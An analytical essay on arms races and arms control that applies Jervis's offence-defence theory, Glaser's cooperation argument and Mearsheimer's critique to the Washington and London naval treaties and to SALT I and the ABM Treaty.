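The offence-defence balance affects arms races by determining how much each side must spend to offset the other's new forces. Suppose A spends 100 on new forces and B can offset them by spending 50 on defences. If A then needs only 25 to restore its position, each increase is half the last, and the race dies out after the two have spent about 200 in total. If each response instead has to be a fifth larger than the last increase, B spends 120, A spends 144, and the race has no natural end. The balance also affects crises. If moving first gives a large advantage, a government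 that thinks war is likely has a reason to start it, even if it would have preferred peace.

Geography and technology mainly determine whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Oceans, mountains and large rivers help defenders. Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbours used also helped defenders, because it complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including Russia's. There is no good defence against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argues that the threat of retaliation has the same effect as a strong defence.

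Jervis's other condition is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A peaceful state that can buy weapons useful only for defence can protect itself without alarming anybody. Other states then learn something about its intentions, and they get warning if it later starts to buy offensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
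|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. Arms races are likely and crises tend to become wars. | One state's arms still worry others, but all can be fairly safe at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of attack, but aggression may succeed. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

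Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right-hand case. Fortifications usually made attack harder than defence, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also invade a neighbour. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left-hand case, because leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that whichever army moved first would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they would have been in the safest of the four cases, and each army would have rushed to its own trenches instead of attacking.

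That example is persuasive about the danger but awkward for the theory, because the same continent in the same years belongs in opposite corners of the table depending on whether one considers what the weapons could do or what governments thought they could do. Jervis concedes that there is no simple way to tell whether offence or defence has the advantage. Early studies of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defence's advantage, but later studies questioned this. A government will struggle to judge the balance before a war if experts cannot settle it afterwards.

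Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is no easier. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that the answer depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, even though such missiles seem purely defensive. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, sensibly replied that a weapon can be clearly offensive or clearly defensive even if nobody can draw an exact line between the two. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery were especially useful for breaking through fortifications, as most delegations to the interwar talks agreed.

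Nuclear deterrence reverses some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". A weapon aimed at cities is defensive in this sense if its owner could credibly use it only in retaliation, whereas a missile defence that shielded those cities might free its owner to attack. Jervis was most hopeful about submarine-launched missiles. These are of little use against the other side's submarines, so each country could decide how many it needed without counting its rival's. He saw that this would not hold if governments thought a larger force would impress third parties, or that they could fight a limited nuclear war in stages. Both beliefs had influential supporters in Washington at the time.

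### Glaser's argument for cooperation as self-help

Jervis explained when peaceful states can be safe together. Glaser built on this idea in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), accepting the premises of structural realism but rejecting the usual conclusion that they lead states to prefer competition. Cooperation is one way a state can help itself, and whether it is the best way depends on the alternatives.

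Glaser argues that arms competition is dangerous too, in reply to realists who warn against arms control, usually because the other side might cheat. A state may lose an arms race because its rival turns out to be richer or better at designing weapons. Even a tie can leave both states worse off if they finish with forces better suited to attack. A prudent government has to compare the risks of competing with the risk of being cheated. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the rival will gain a dangerous lead by cheating, and a 30 per cent chance that the rival will gain the same lead in an open race, the treaty is the more cautious choice.

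An arms build-up may also make a frightened rival more willing to expand for safety, and may persuade it that the state arming against it is greedy. Glaser had earlier complained that analyses of military strategy often overlooked these political effects and so recommended policies that reduced a state's security. A security-seeking state therefore has reason to want its rival to feel safe. Glaser uses the same reasoning to answer the concern about relative gains. If an agreement makes the partner safer, and a safer partner is less likely to attack, then nobody loses when the partner gains more. This argument is weaker when the agreement gives the partner military strength that it could use for other purposes if its aims changed.

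The best policy for a security-seeking state depends partly on its position in Jervis's table. If defence has the advantage and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, the state can buy defensive weapons without an agreement, and a treaty adds little. If defence has the advantage but the two kinds of weapon look alike, moderate forces may be enough, and an agreement on numbers can save money and prevent a slow arms race that neither side wants.

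Treaties are most useful where offence has the advantage but offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Without a treaty, both states would buy offensive weapons, because defending without them would cost too much. An agreement to limit these weapons makes both states safer, but it needs good verification because a state that cheated would gain a great deal. Where offence has the advantage and the weapons look alike, negotiators cannot single out the dangerous ones, and a small hidden lead may decide a war. Glaser accepts that arming may then be the best choice even for a state that wants only safety, so his argument supports arms control only under some conditions.

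Unilateral restraint means buying fewer offensive weapons than a state could, or giving some up, without waiting for the rival to agree. It leaves the state weaker if the rival is greedy, so it suits a state secure enough to accept that risk. Its main attraction is that it may convince the rival that the state is peaceful. Any government can say that it is peaceful. Restraint is informative only if a greedy government would be more reluctant to show it, because it would need those weapons for its plans.

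The treaties that reveal most about a rival's motives are the ones that a greedy state would find hardest to sign. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or greedy, and that a security-seeking rival would accept a limit on offensive weapons 80 per cent of the time and a greedy one 20 per cent of the time. If the rival accepts, the chance that it is security-seeking rises from 50 to 80 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1)). In the Stag Hunt, assuming that security-seeking states reciprocate and greedy ones do not, this passes the two-thirds threshold, so the government should hold back from arming. But if a greedy rival would accept 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the limit covers weapons it did not much want, the chance rises only to 57 per cent and the government should go on arming.

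The same reasoning explains why large gestures are rare. The more a state gives up, the more convincing its restraint is, but the more it loses if it has misjudged its rival. A greedy rival might also take restraint for weakness and be harder to deter afterwards.

Glaser (2010) later developed these ideas into a full theory in *Rational Theory of International Politics*. In this theory, a state's strategy depends on its own motives, its material situation (power together with the offence–defence balance) and its information, above all about the rival's motives. Information explains why a possible Iranian bomb worries the United States far more than Britain's existing nuclear arsenal does. Summarising the book in GW Research, Glaser argued that an arms race is sometimes a state's best option, but that three famous ones were mistakes that reduced the security of the states that chose them: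 Germany's naval challenge to Britain before the First World War, Japan's naval challenge to the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with several warheads in the 1970s. He was fairly optimistic about China because he thought the Pacific and nuclear weapons would allow both China and the United States to protect their vital interests, though he considered Taiwan a dangerous exception.

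### Mearsheimer's criticism

If those races were mistakes, great powers make large mistakes, and Mearsheimer built his criticism on this admission. In *Realists as Idealists* (2011), he says he does not find the offence–defence balance useful and does not believe states can meaningfully signal their intentions, but he sets both objections aside and grants Glaser the theory. He objects that the theory is normative, meaning it prescribes what states should do, and that it explains little of what they have done. Other defensive realists, such as Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, explain reckless behaviour with a second theory, about politics inside states. Snyder, for instance, argues that governments run by coalitions of powerful interest groups are prone to foolish expansion. Glaser has no such theory, so he cannot say when states will start to follow his advice.

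Mearsheimer's second objection is more damaging. The great powers will not all adopt Glaser's theory at once, so advice that would be good if every state followed it could be bad for the first state to do so. That state will live among others that still behave recklessly, as Germany and Japan did when they began wars that destroyed them. Reckless states are harder to deter because they may attack when a sensible government would not. Allies may also fail to appear, or may be foolish themselves. Mearsheimer argues that in such a world, a rational state that wants only to survive should try to be much stronger than everyone else and seriously consider preventive war against a rising power.

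In GW Research, Glaser says his theory is meant to explain the past as well as guide policy, and that the book uses it to explain the end of the Cold War and Hitler's bid to dominate Europe. This only partly answers the first objection. A theory of rational choice can explain the cases in which states chose well, but when Glaser calls an arms race a mistake, he has shown that the international situation did not require it. Something else has to explain why it happened. Showing that the situation did not require the race is still enough to undermine the claim that anarchy forces states to compete, even if it can't predict what they will do next.

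Glaser's framework also partly addresses the problem of the first state to convert. It does not require a state to trust a dangerous neighbour, because evidence that a rival is reckless is information about the rival and can justify arming against it, just as evidence of greed can. Mearsheimer acknowledges that if a state goes on the offensive to protect itself from reckless rivals, as he recommends, they may feel more threatened and become more aggressive. His argument also borrows Glaser's reading of history, though he says in a footnote that he often sees calculation where defensive realists see recklessness. If he is right, the first states to convert would face fewer reckless rivals but more calculating ones that see advantages in aggression.

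The remaining disagreement, which Glenn Snyder had identified, is about how much safety is enough. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, likewise finds that Mearsheimer's stated premises do not support his conclusion on their own. They would also require states to seek absolute security, which Slenzok considers an implausible goal. A government that does not seek absolute security has to weigh a small risk of attack against the drawbacks of removing that risk, including how its rivals would react. A dominant position might still be worth having if a state could gain it with little sacrifice, but Germany's experience in both world wars suggests that it cannot.

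### How low can arms fall?

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma treats arming as a payoff and leaves out war. The American political scientist James Fearon includes war in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), which models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state win a war, but they also improve its bargaining position in disputes that never lead to fighting, so each state is tempted to build more even in peacetime. If both do, the advantages cancel out and both have wasted their money. Fearon shows that they can keep their arms below that level with no one to enforce the bargain, because each knows that if it built up its arms, the other would too.

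However, the two states cannot disarm completely. When both have very few weapons, a small and rapid build-up gives one of them an overwhelming lead, and it can attack and eliminate its rival before the rival catches up. The threat of punishment in later rounds does not deter this attack, because no rival would be left to carry it out. Both states therefore have to keep enough arms that neither would gain by rearming quickly and attacking.

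A much simpler calculation than Fearon's shows where such a floor comes from. Suppose everything the two states have is worth 100, and each holds half of it in peacetime. In war the winner takes all, the attacker loses 20 from the fighting whether or not it wins, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' weapons. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 70 per cent. If a state can add 20 weapons before its rival responds, and we ignore the cost of those weapons, both states must already have at least 15 each to keep attack from being worthwhile. At 15 each, a state that adds 20 has 35 weapons against 15, which gives it a chance of exactly 70 per cent. At 10 each, it would have 30 against 10, a 75 per cent chance, and attacking would be worthwhile.

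The floor, which is the number of weapons each state needs to keep the peace, depends on warning, the attacker's losses from fighting, and greed. If the rival can respond after only 10 new weapons, the floor falls to 7.5 each, so better warning permits deeper cuts. If the attacker loses 40 from fighting instead of 20, it falls to 2.5. Greed raises the floor, so if one state values taking everything at 120 instead of 100, both need 50 weapons. Below the floor, lower limits make attack more tempting, even if both states obey the treaty until one of them breaks out.

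## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War, but were building battleships against one another when it ended. In 1921 American yards were building seven battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster but less heavily armoured. Japan planned eight of each and treated the United States as its "hypothetical enemy". Britain had cancelled three large ships at the end of the war, hoping the Americans would slow down too, but they did not. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, feared that a naval race with the United States would bring the same tension as the race with Germany before 1914, as John Maurer recounts in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994).

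On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building at once and scrap ships he named. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922. Unlike the Treaty of Versailles, it was an agreement among victors, and it limited the ships that most admirals still thought would decide a war at sea.

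### The Washington terms

The treaty, which Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) reproduces, defined a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. In practice this meant battleships and battlecruisers. The five powers accepted these ceilings:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
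|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred its signatories from starting new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also had to dispose of every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that was not on an agreed list. For most of these ships, they had six months to remove the guns and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink the hull, break it up or turn it into a target. At first Britain kept 22 ships, the United States 18 and Japan 10. The wargame publisher Admiralty Trilogy, in *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), puts the total for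 scrapping at over 1.6 million tons, about three times the American allowance.

Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen the Philippines or Guam, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa (now Taiwan) or several of its smaller island groups. The freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore, where Britain later developed its main base in the Far East.

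### Sixty per cent or seventy

Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American tonnage even though its naval planners had held since 1907 that it needed 70. Sadao Asada, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, explains that the planners assumed a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be about 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, so they expected Japan to win. At 60 per cent, it would be about 1.67 times as strong, and they expected Japan to lose.

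Japanese intelligence reports indicated that the US Navy also wanted a three-to-two margin for an offensive across the Pacific. The ratio was harder to settle because the two navies agreed on the margin an offensive needed. Any ratio that let Japan feel safe would make it doubtful that an American fleet could fight its way to the Philippines. In Grieco's formula, both sides had a high k, meaning that they were very sensitive to gaps between their own gains and the other's.

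Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, was more worried about what would happen without a treaty. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States, and an open race could easily have left it with less than 60 per cent. He also thought that avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence. Some seventy years later, Glaser recommended the same comparison between the risks of an agreement and the risks of competing.

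The delegation's chief naval expert, Kato Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He argued that because the United States could turn its industry to war production once fighting began, a poorer country needed a larger navy in peacetime. He thought Japan was entitled to full equality and that 70 per cent was already a concession. His strategic argument is serious, because a limit on existing forces favours whichever side can rearm faster once the limit ends. Kato Tomosaburo overruled him. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that for him war with America started now.

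The freeze on bases gave Kato Tomosaburo something to show at home for his concession. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Pell's American record of a 1936 meeting, quotes the minutes of Kato's talks with Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, in December 1921. Kato asked how he could justify 60 per cent to his own people, and said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. He asked for a freeze on Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and got it for Guam and the Philippines. According to *Naval History*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports of what Japan would need in order to agree.

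Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would have to cross the western Pacific and fight with nowhere nearby to repair and resupply. To illustrate, suppose that this left one American ship in seven unable to fight. The Americans would then have about 8.6 ships, rather than ten, for every six Japanese ones. That is a ratio of 1.43 to 1, the same as if Japan had 70 per cent of American strength and the whole American fleet could fight. Distance could thus make up for missing tonnage. The freeze also made it harder for a Japanese fleet to operate near Hawaii, so both countries became easier to defend. In Jervis's terms, the agreement shifted the offence–defence balance towards defence.

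American naval critics thought Japan had gained more from the Washington treaties than the United States had. One attack, reproduced in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), dismisses the quarrel over six or seven ships as "a cloud of dust" hiding Japan's real objective. The critics probably overstated what the United States had given up. At a 1936 meeting, General Stanley Embick said the army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the islands for 38 years without fortifying them.

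### Why battleships but not aircraft or armies

The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started a new capital ship or carrier and how large the ship would be. For everything else, governments relied on spies and the press.

This was enough for battleships, which took years to build in open yards. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites British records that show officials were relaxed about cheating. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to hear before long, "from one source or another", if anyone started a battleship or a submarine. In 1932 it still thought inspection unnecessary for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. A navy might hide a few extra tons on each ship, but the Admiralty was confident that others would notice a large excess. The French also thought it hard to lay a keel secretly. A country that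 spotted a forbidden battleship would have years to respond before the ship could fight, so a cheat had little to gain.

Coe and Vaynman are right that no government had to let foreign inspectors into its yards. Their conclusion that the treaties worked without any cooperative monitoring is slightly too strong, because they count voluntary reports as cooperation and the treaty required reports on each new ship.

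Aircraft and armies were much harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a government could convert the airliners themselves. British officials wrote of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and the Americans ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Conscription caused a similar problem on land. A country that trained its young men and sent them home could call them back quickly, so the size of its standing army was a poor measure of the army it could soon have. The British also noted that French conscripts included first-rate mechanics who could expand the air force in an emergency.

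Inspection could have helped. After 1919 the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament, and both British and French officials thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement on land and air forces. Britain refused to accept them for itself because they would have revealed its weakness. According to an Admiralty memorandum of 1932, some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little that promise was worth. The Americans similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about their defences in the Philippines.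 Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

The difficulty of verification explains why governments did not limit aircraft and armies better than it explains why the Washington treaty did not cap the number of cruisers or submarines. Dockyards built cruisers and submarines in view, as they did battleships, and the Admiralty expected to hear about a new submarine as readily as a new battleship. Governments could probably have verified such limits in 1922, but they disagreed about what the limits should be.

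### Competition moves to smaller ships

*Treaty Cruiser* recounts that the United States proposed a cap on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and other smaller surface warships. France refused because it had reluctantly accepted the same battleship tonnage as Italy and wanted freedom to build smaller ships. The final treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies responded by building cruisers up to these limits. According to *Warships After London*, Japan and France in particular used such ships, along with submarines, to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

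In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships, but failed to agree. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its global empire, the Americans wanted the same ratio as for battleships, and the Japanese navy wanted a ratio of 70 per cent. Once again, equal numbers would not have meant equal security, because Britain had far more sea routes to defend.

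The Depression made governments keener to save money, and at London in 1930 the three countries agreed on totals for the end of 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnages:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
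| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The negotiators had given Japan just under 70 per cent (69.75) of the American tonnage overall, but only 60 per cent in the heavy cruisers that both navies valued most. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage in 1935, when the next conference was due. The treaty extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936 and took nine older capital ships out of service, five British, three American and one Japanese. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits. If shipbuilding by them or any other outside country threatened Britain, the United States or Japan, the threatened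 country could exceed its limits and the other two could build more in proportion.

The treaty caused a political crisis in Tokyo. The cabinet had originally demanded 70 per cent in heavy cruisers as well, and 78,000 tons of submarines, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, tried to persuade the emperor to block the agreement. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, argued that rejecting it could start a race Japan would lose, and he won ratification. A gunman shot him six weeks later, and he died after several months. Kato Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential naval posts.

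Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan then left the League of Nations and demanded the same naval ceiling as Britain and the United States. Because the American fleet would have to cross an ocean to fight, equal fleets would have made Japan clearly superior in its own waters. When the other two would not agree, Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 (Cultural Japan) that it was ending the Washington treaty. It walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. Britain, France and the United States agreed a successor treaty without Japan.

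### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

A follower of Waltz could say that the Washington treaty merely recorded the balance of power. Hughes said something similar. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram to Tokyo, he explained that he had based the ratio on existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. By his count, Japan had closer to five ships than six for every ten American ones. Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument Maurer discusses, thinks domestic politics would have limited battleship building anyway, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. In 1927 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, called treaty limits welcome but unnecessary, because reason and each country's economic circumstances were the real limits on navies.

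Some of the later history supports this view. In the 1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers, which the treaty allowed, but at first funded only two. By the mid-1930s governments saw warship orders as a way to revive their economies, so they had lost one reason for restraint. Japan's aims had also changed, and the treaty could not restrain it.

Maurer's evidence from 1921 suggests that Britain and the United States were likely to keep building battleships. Lloyd George had twice failed to reach a naval agreement with the Americans in 1919, and in the winter of 1920–21 his government reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, expected the Americans to finish the ships they had started even if there was an agreement, and the British government was resigned to building at least eight in reply. Maurer thinks the most likely outcome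 of the conference was an agreement that allowed a large build-up. Legislatures might still have cut the programmes, as Berkowitz supposes, but refusing money for battleships is easier when the rival has also stopped building them.

The ratio also matched existing fleets much better than it matched the capacity to build new ones. The United States had the world's largest economy and could have outbuilt both Britain and Japan. If power includes industrial strength, as it does for Waltz, the treaty fixed a balance that the United States could have overturned.

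Defensive realists can argue that the treaties spared countries that mainly wanted security more than a decade of battleship building. Coe and Vaynman find that the signatories spent less on large warships but continued to arm in other ways, and they attribute the treaties' end to political changes in Germany and Japan.

This account is weakest on Japan's motives in 1922. Asada describes Japanese policy in China and Siberia during the First World War as frankly expansionist. Signing the treaty did little to show that this had changed, because a greedy government that expected to lose an arms race would also have accepted 60 per cent and a freeze on American bases. The dispute between the two Katos suggests Japan had no single view of what its security required. One faction was willing to seek safety through agreement, but its opponents later took control of the navy.

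Japan's naval leaders may have misjudged their country's interests. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that arms control gave Japan important strategic benefits that these leaders did not recognise, and Glaser counts Japan's naval challenge in the 1930s among the arms races that were mistakes. If these accounts are right, anarchy did not force Japan out of the treaties. Mearsheimer could still reply that a country whose rival makes such mistakes needs to be ready for them.

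The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unready, with Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Goldstein and Maurer likewise say that the limits kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough. But for most types of ship, American budgets had been the tighter constraint. Franklin Roosevelt began strengthening the navy soon after taking office in 1933, and the next year Congress approved more than a hundred ships, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The London treaty did stop the United States from starting any battleships until 1937. It also stopped Japan, whose first battleship built after the limits ended, the giant *Yamato*, entered service only after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

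## SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Both were building long-range nuclear missiles and working on ways to shoot them down. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

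### What the agreements limited

The ABM Treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a defence of the whole country. Article V banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but Congress soon closed it.

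The limits on launchers were less even. The letter in which the Department of State (1972) submitted both agreements to Nixon gives these figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

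The United States had to retire an older launcher for every submarine launcher it added beyond 656, and the Soviet Union had to do the same beyond 740. The Soviet Union could therefore keep about 2,360 launchers in total and the United States 1,710.

The United States accepted the smaller number partly because the agreement left out weapons in which it led. It had about 450 B-52 bombers, against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers. It was also ahead in MIRV technology, which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The State Department's letter noted that the United States could go on converting its launchers for two new MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a secret paper that prepared American officials for the agreements' critics, the Minuteman force would go from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new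 silos. Poseidon could carry ten warheads, so a submarine with 16 Poseidons could carry 160.

### How a defence can help an attacker

Missile defence is the clearest test of the offence–defence argument because an interceptor, which cannot destroy a city or take territory, seems as defensive as a weapon can be. Yet Jervis thought that a state protected by interceptors might be free to attack.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy all but 100 of the victim's. The attacker has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. When the victim fires its remaining 100 warheads, about 20 get through. If the victim had fired all 1,000 first, the same interceptors would have stopped about 80 and let 920 through. The interceptors stop 80 per cent of a weakened retaliation but only 8 per cent of a full attack, so they help a country far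 more if it strikes first than if it waits to be attacked.

Waltz could reply that 20 warheads on 20 cities would deter anybody. But a government on the receiving end cannot be sure that 20 would arrive. With 200 interceptors, two for each warhead, the number falls to about 4. A cautious planner who wants 100 warheads to arrive needs 180 to survive the first strike, because the original 100 interceptors will stop about 80 of them. If only one warhead in ten survives, the country needs 1,800 in all. The rival's 100 interceptors have become a reason to build 800 more warheads, and the rival may see those as preparation for an attack. (The country could instead hide or protect its weapons better. If 18 per cent survived, the original 1,000 would be enough.)

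Interceptors placed around missile silos, by contrast, help the retaliatory force survive. This is the best argument for the silo site that the treaty allowed, but it was not a strong argument for Safeguard, the system the United States was then building. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, cites a White House staff estimate from January 1971 that, against the worst threat officials foresaw for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence.

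Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at first drew the opposite conclusion from Jervis. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He suspected that the damage the Soviets could do would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Three years later he defended the treaty to Congress, arguing that it "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". He had changed his mind about whether the United States should want to weaken the Soviet ability to retaliate, or at least about whether it could.

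The United States planned to strike even the missile defence that the treaty permitted. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American war plans still called for massive strikes on the Moscow interceptors at the start of a general nuclear war. General Lee Butler received a briefing on those plans in 1991, the year he took command of the bomber and missile forces.

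### Counting launchers from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. It asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show that American officials did not really want inspectors either. An inspector checking re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back down through the atmosphere, might have learned how American warheads would get past Soviet defences. But the same officials thought they could not tell whether Moscow was complying without inspectors, so the transparency–security trade-off ruled out a deal.

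By the time of the SALT negotiations, satellites had made verification easier. They could reliably photograph silos and submarines, but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Neither country had to admit foreign inspectors, because each agreed to check the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and a joint commission met to discuss suspicious activity. This was modest but real cooperation, since either country could have made the other's photographs much less useful.

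Coe and Vaynman conclude that satellites explain why a freeze was possible in SALT I but not in 1964. They are probably right that satellites led the United States to drop its demand for inspectors. But American satellites had been returning photographs since 1960, so any effect must have come from better pictures and growing confidence in them. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind. By May 1972, according to an official US Department of Defense history, the Soviet build-up had turned American superiority into rough parity. That change explains the Soviet Union's willingness to accept a freeze better than satellites do.

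In 1983, American satellites detected a serious violation of the treaty. The Soviet Union was building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new radars of this type only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States had a long time to respond because a radar of that size takes years to build and one radar does not defend a country.

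Photographs were much less help with MIRVs, because a silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. According to the briefing notes, the two sides failed to limit MIRVs because of verification. The Americans proposed to ban testing and deployment, which they could observe, whereas the Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but would not accept inspectors. Each proposal also suited the country that made it. The United States had already tested its MIRVs, so a ban on tests would have stopped the Soviets before they caught up. The Soviet proposal allowed tests, so the Soviets could have caught up while the Americans were barred from producing or deploying theirs. The White House was not eager for a ban either. In the same advice of May 1969, Kissinger warned that a ban would weaken American retaliation by limiting the number of warheads.

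### A treaty as a way to compete

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (John D. Maurer, 2018) describes a third position in the dispute over arms control, in which a treaty is a means of competing. (This is not the John Maurer who wrote about the Washington conference.) A government that regards its rival as dangerous may seek limits that restrict the rival more than itself, and drop them when they stop being useful.

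His main evidence comes from the Pentagon. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computers would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed twelve Safeguard sites. The first phase survived a tied Senate vote that August, which Vice President Spiro Agnew broke. When Laird and Packard realised that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites, they began to favour a strict treaty, because it would limit the Soviets to the few sites that Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the arms control agency also wanted strict limits, but because they thought missile defences were dangerous whichever country had them.

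In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed very low limits on missile defenses, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once. Then the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected only missile silos, and the Pentagon regretted the offer. In March 1971 the Americans asked for four sites against the Soviet Union's one. Burr writes that the Soviet delegates found this absurd and wondered why the United States would not stick to its earlier proposal. The Americans later reduced their request to three sites, then two. The Pentagon next proposed placing thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while still limiting the Soviets to defending Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused to pursue this because they had concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality.

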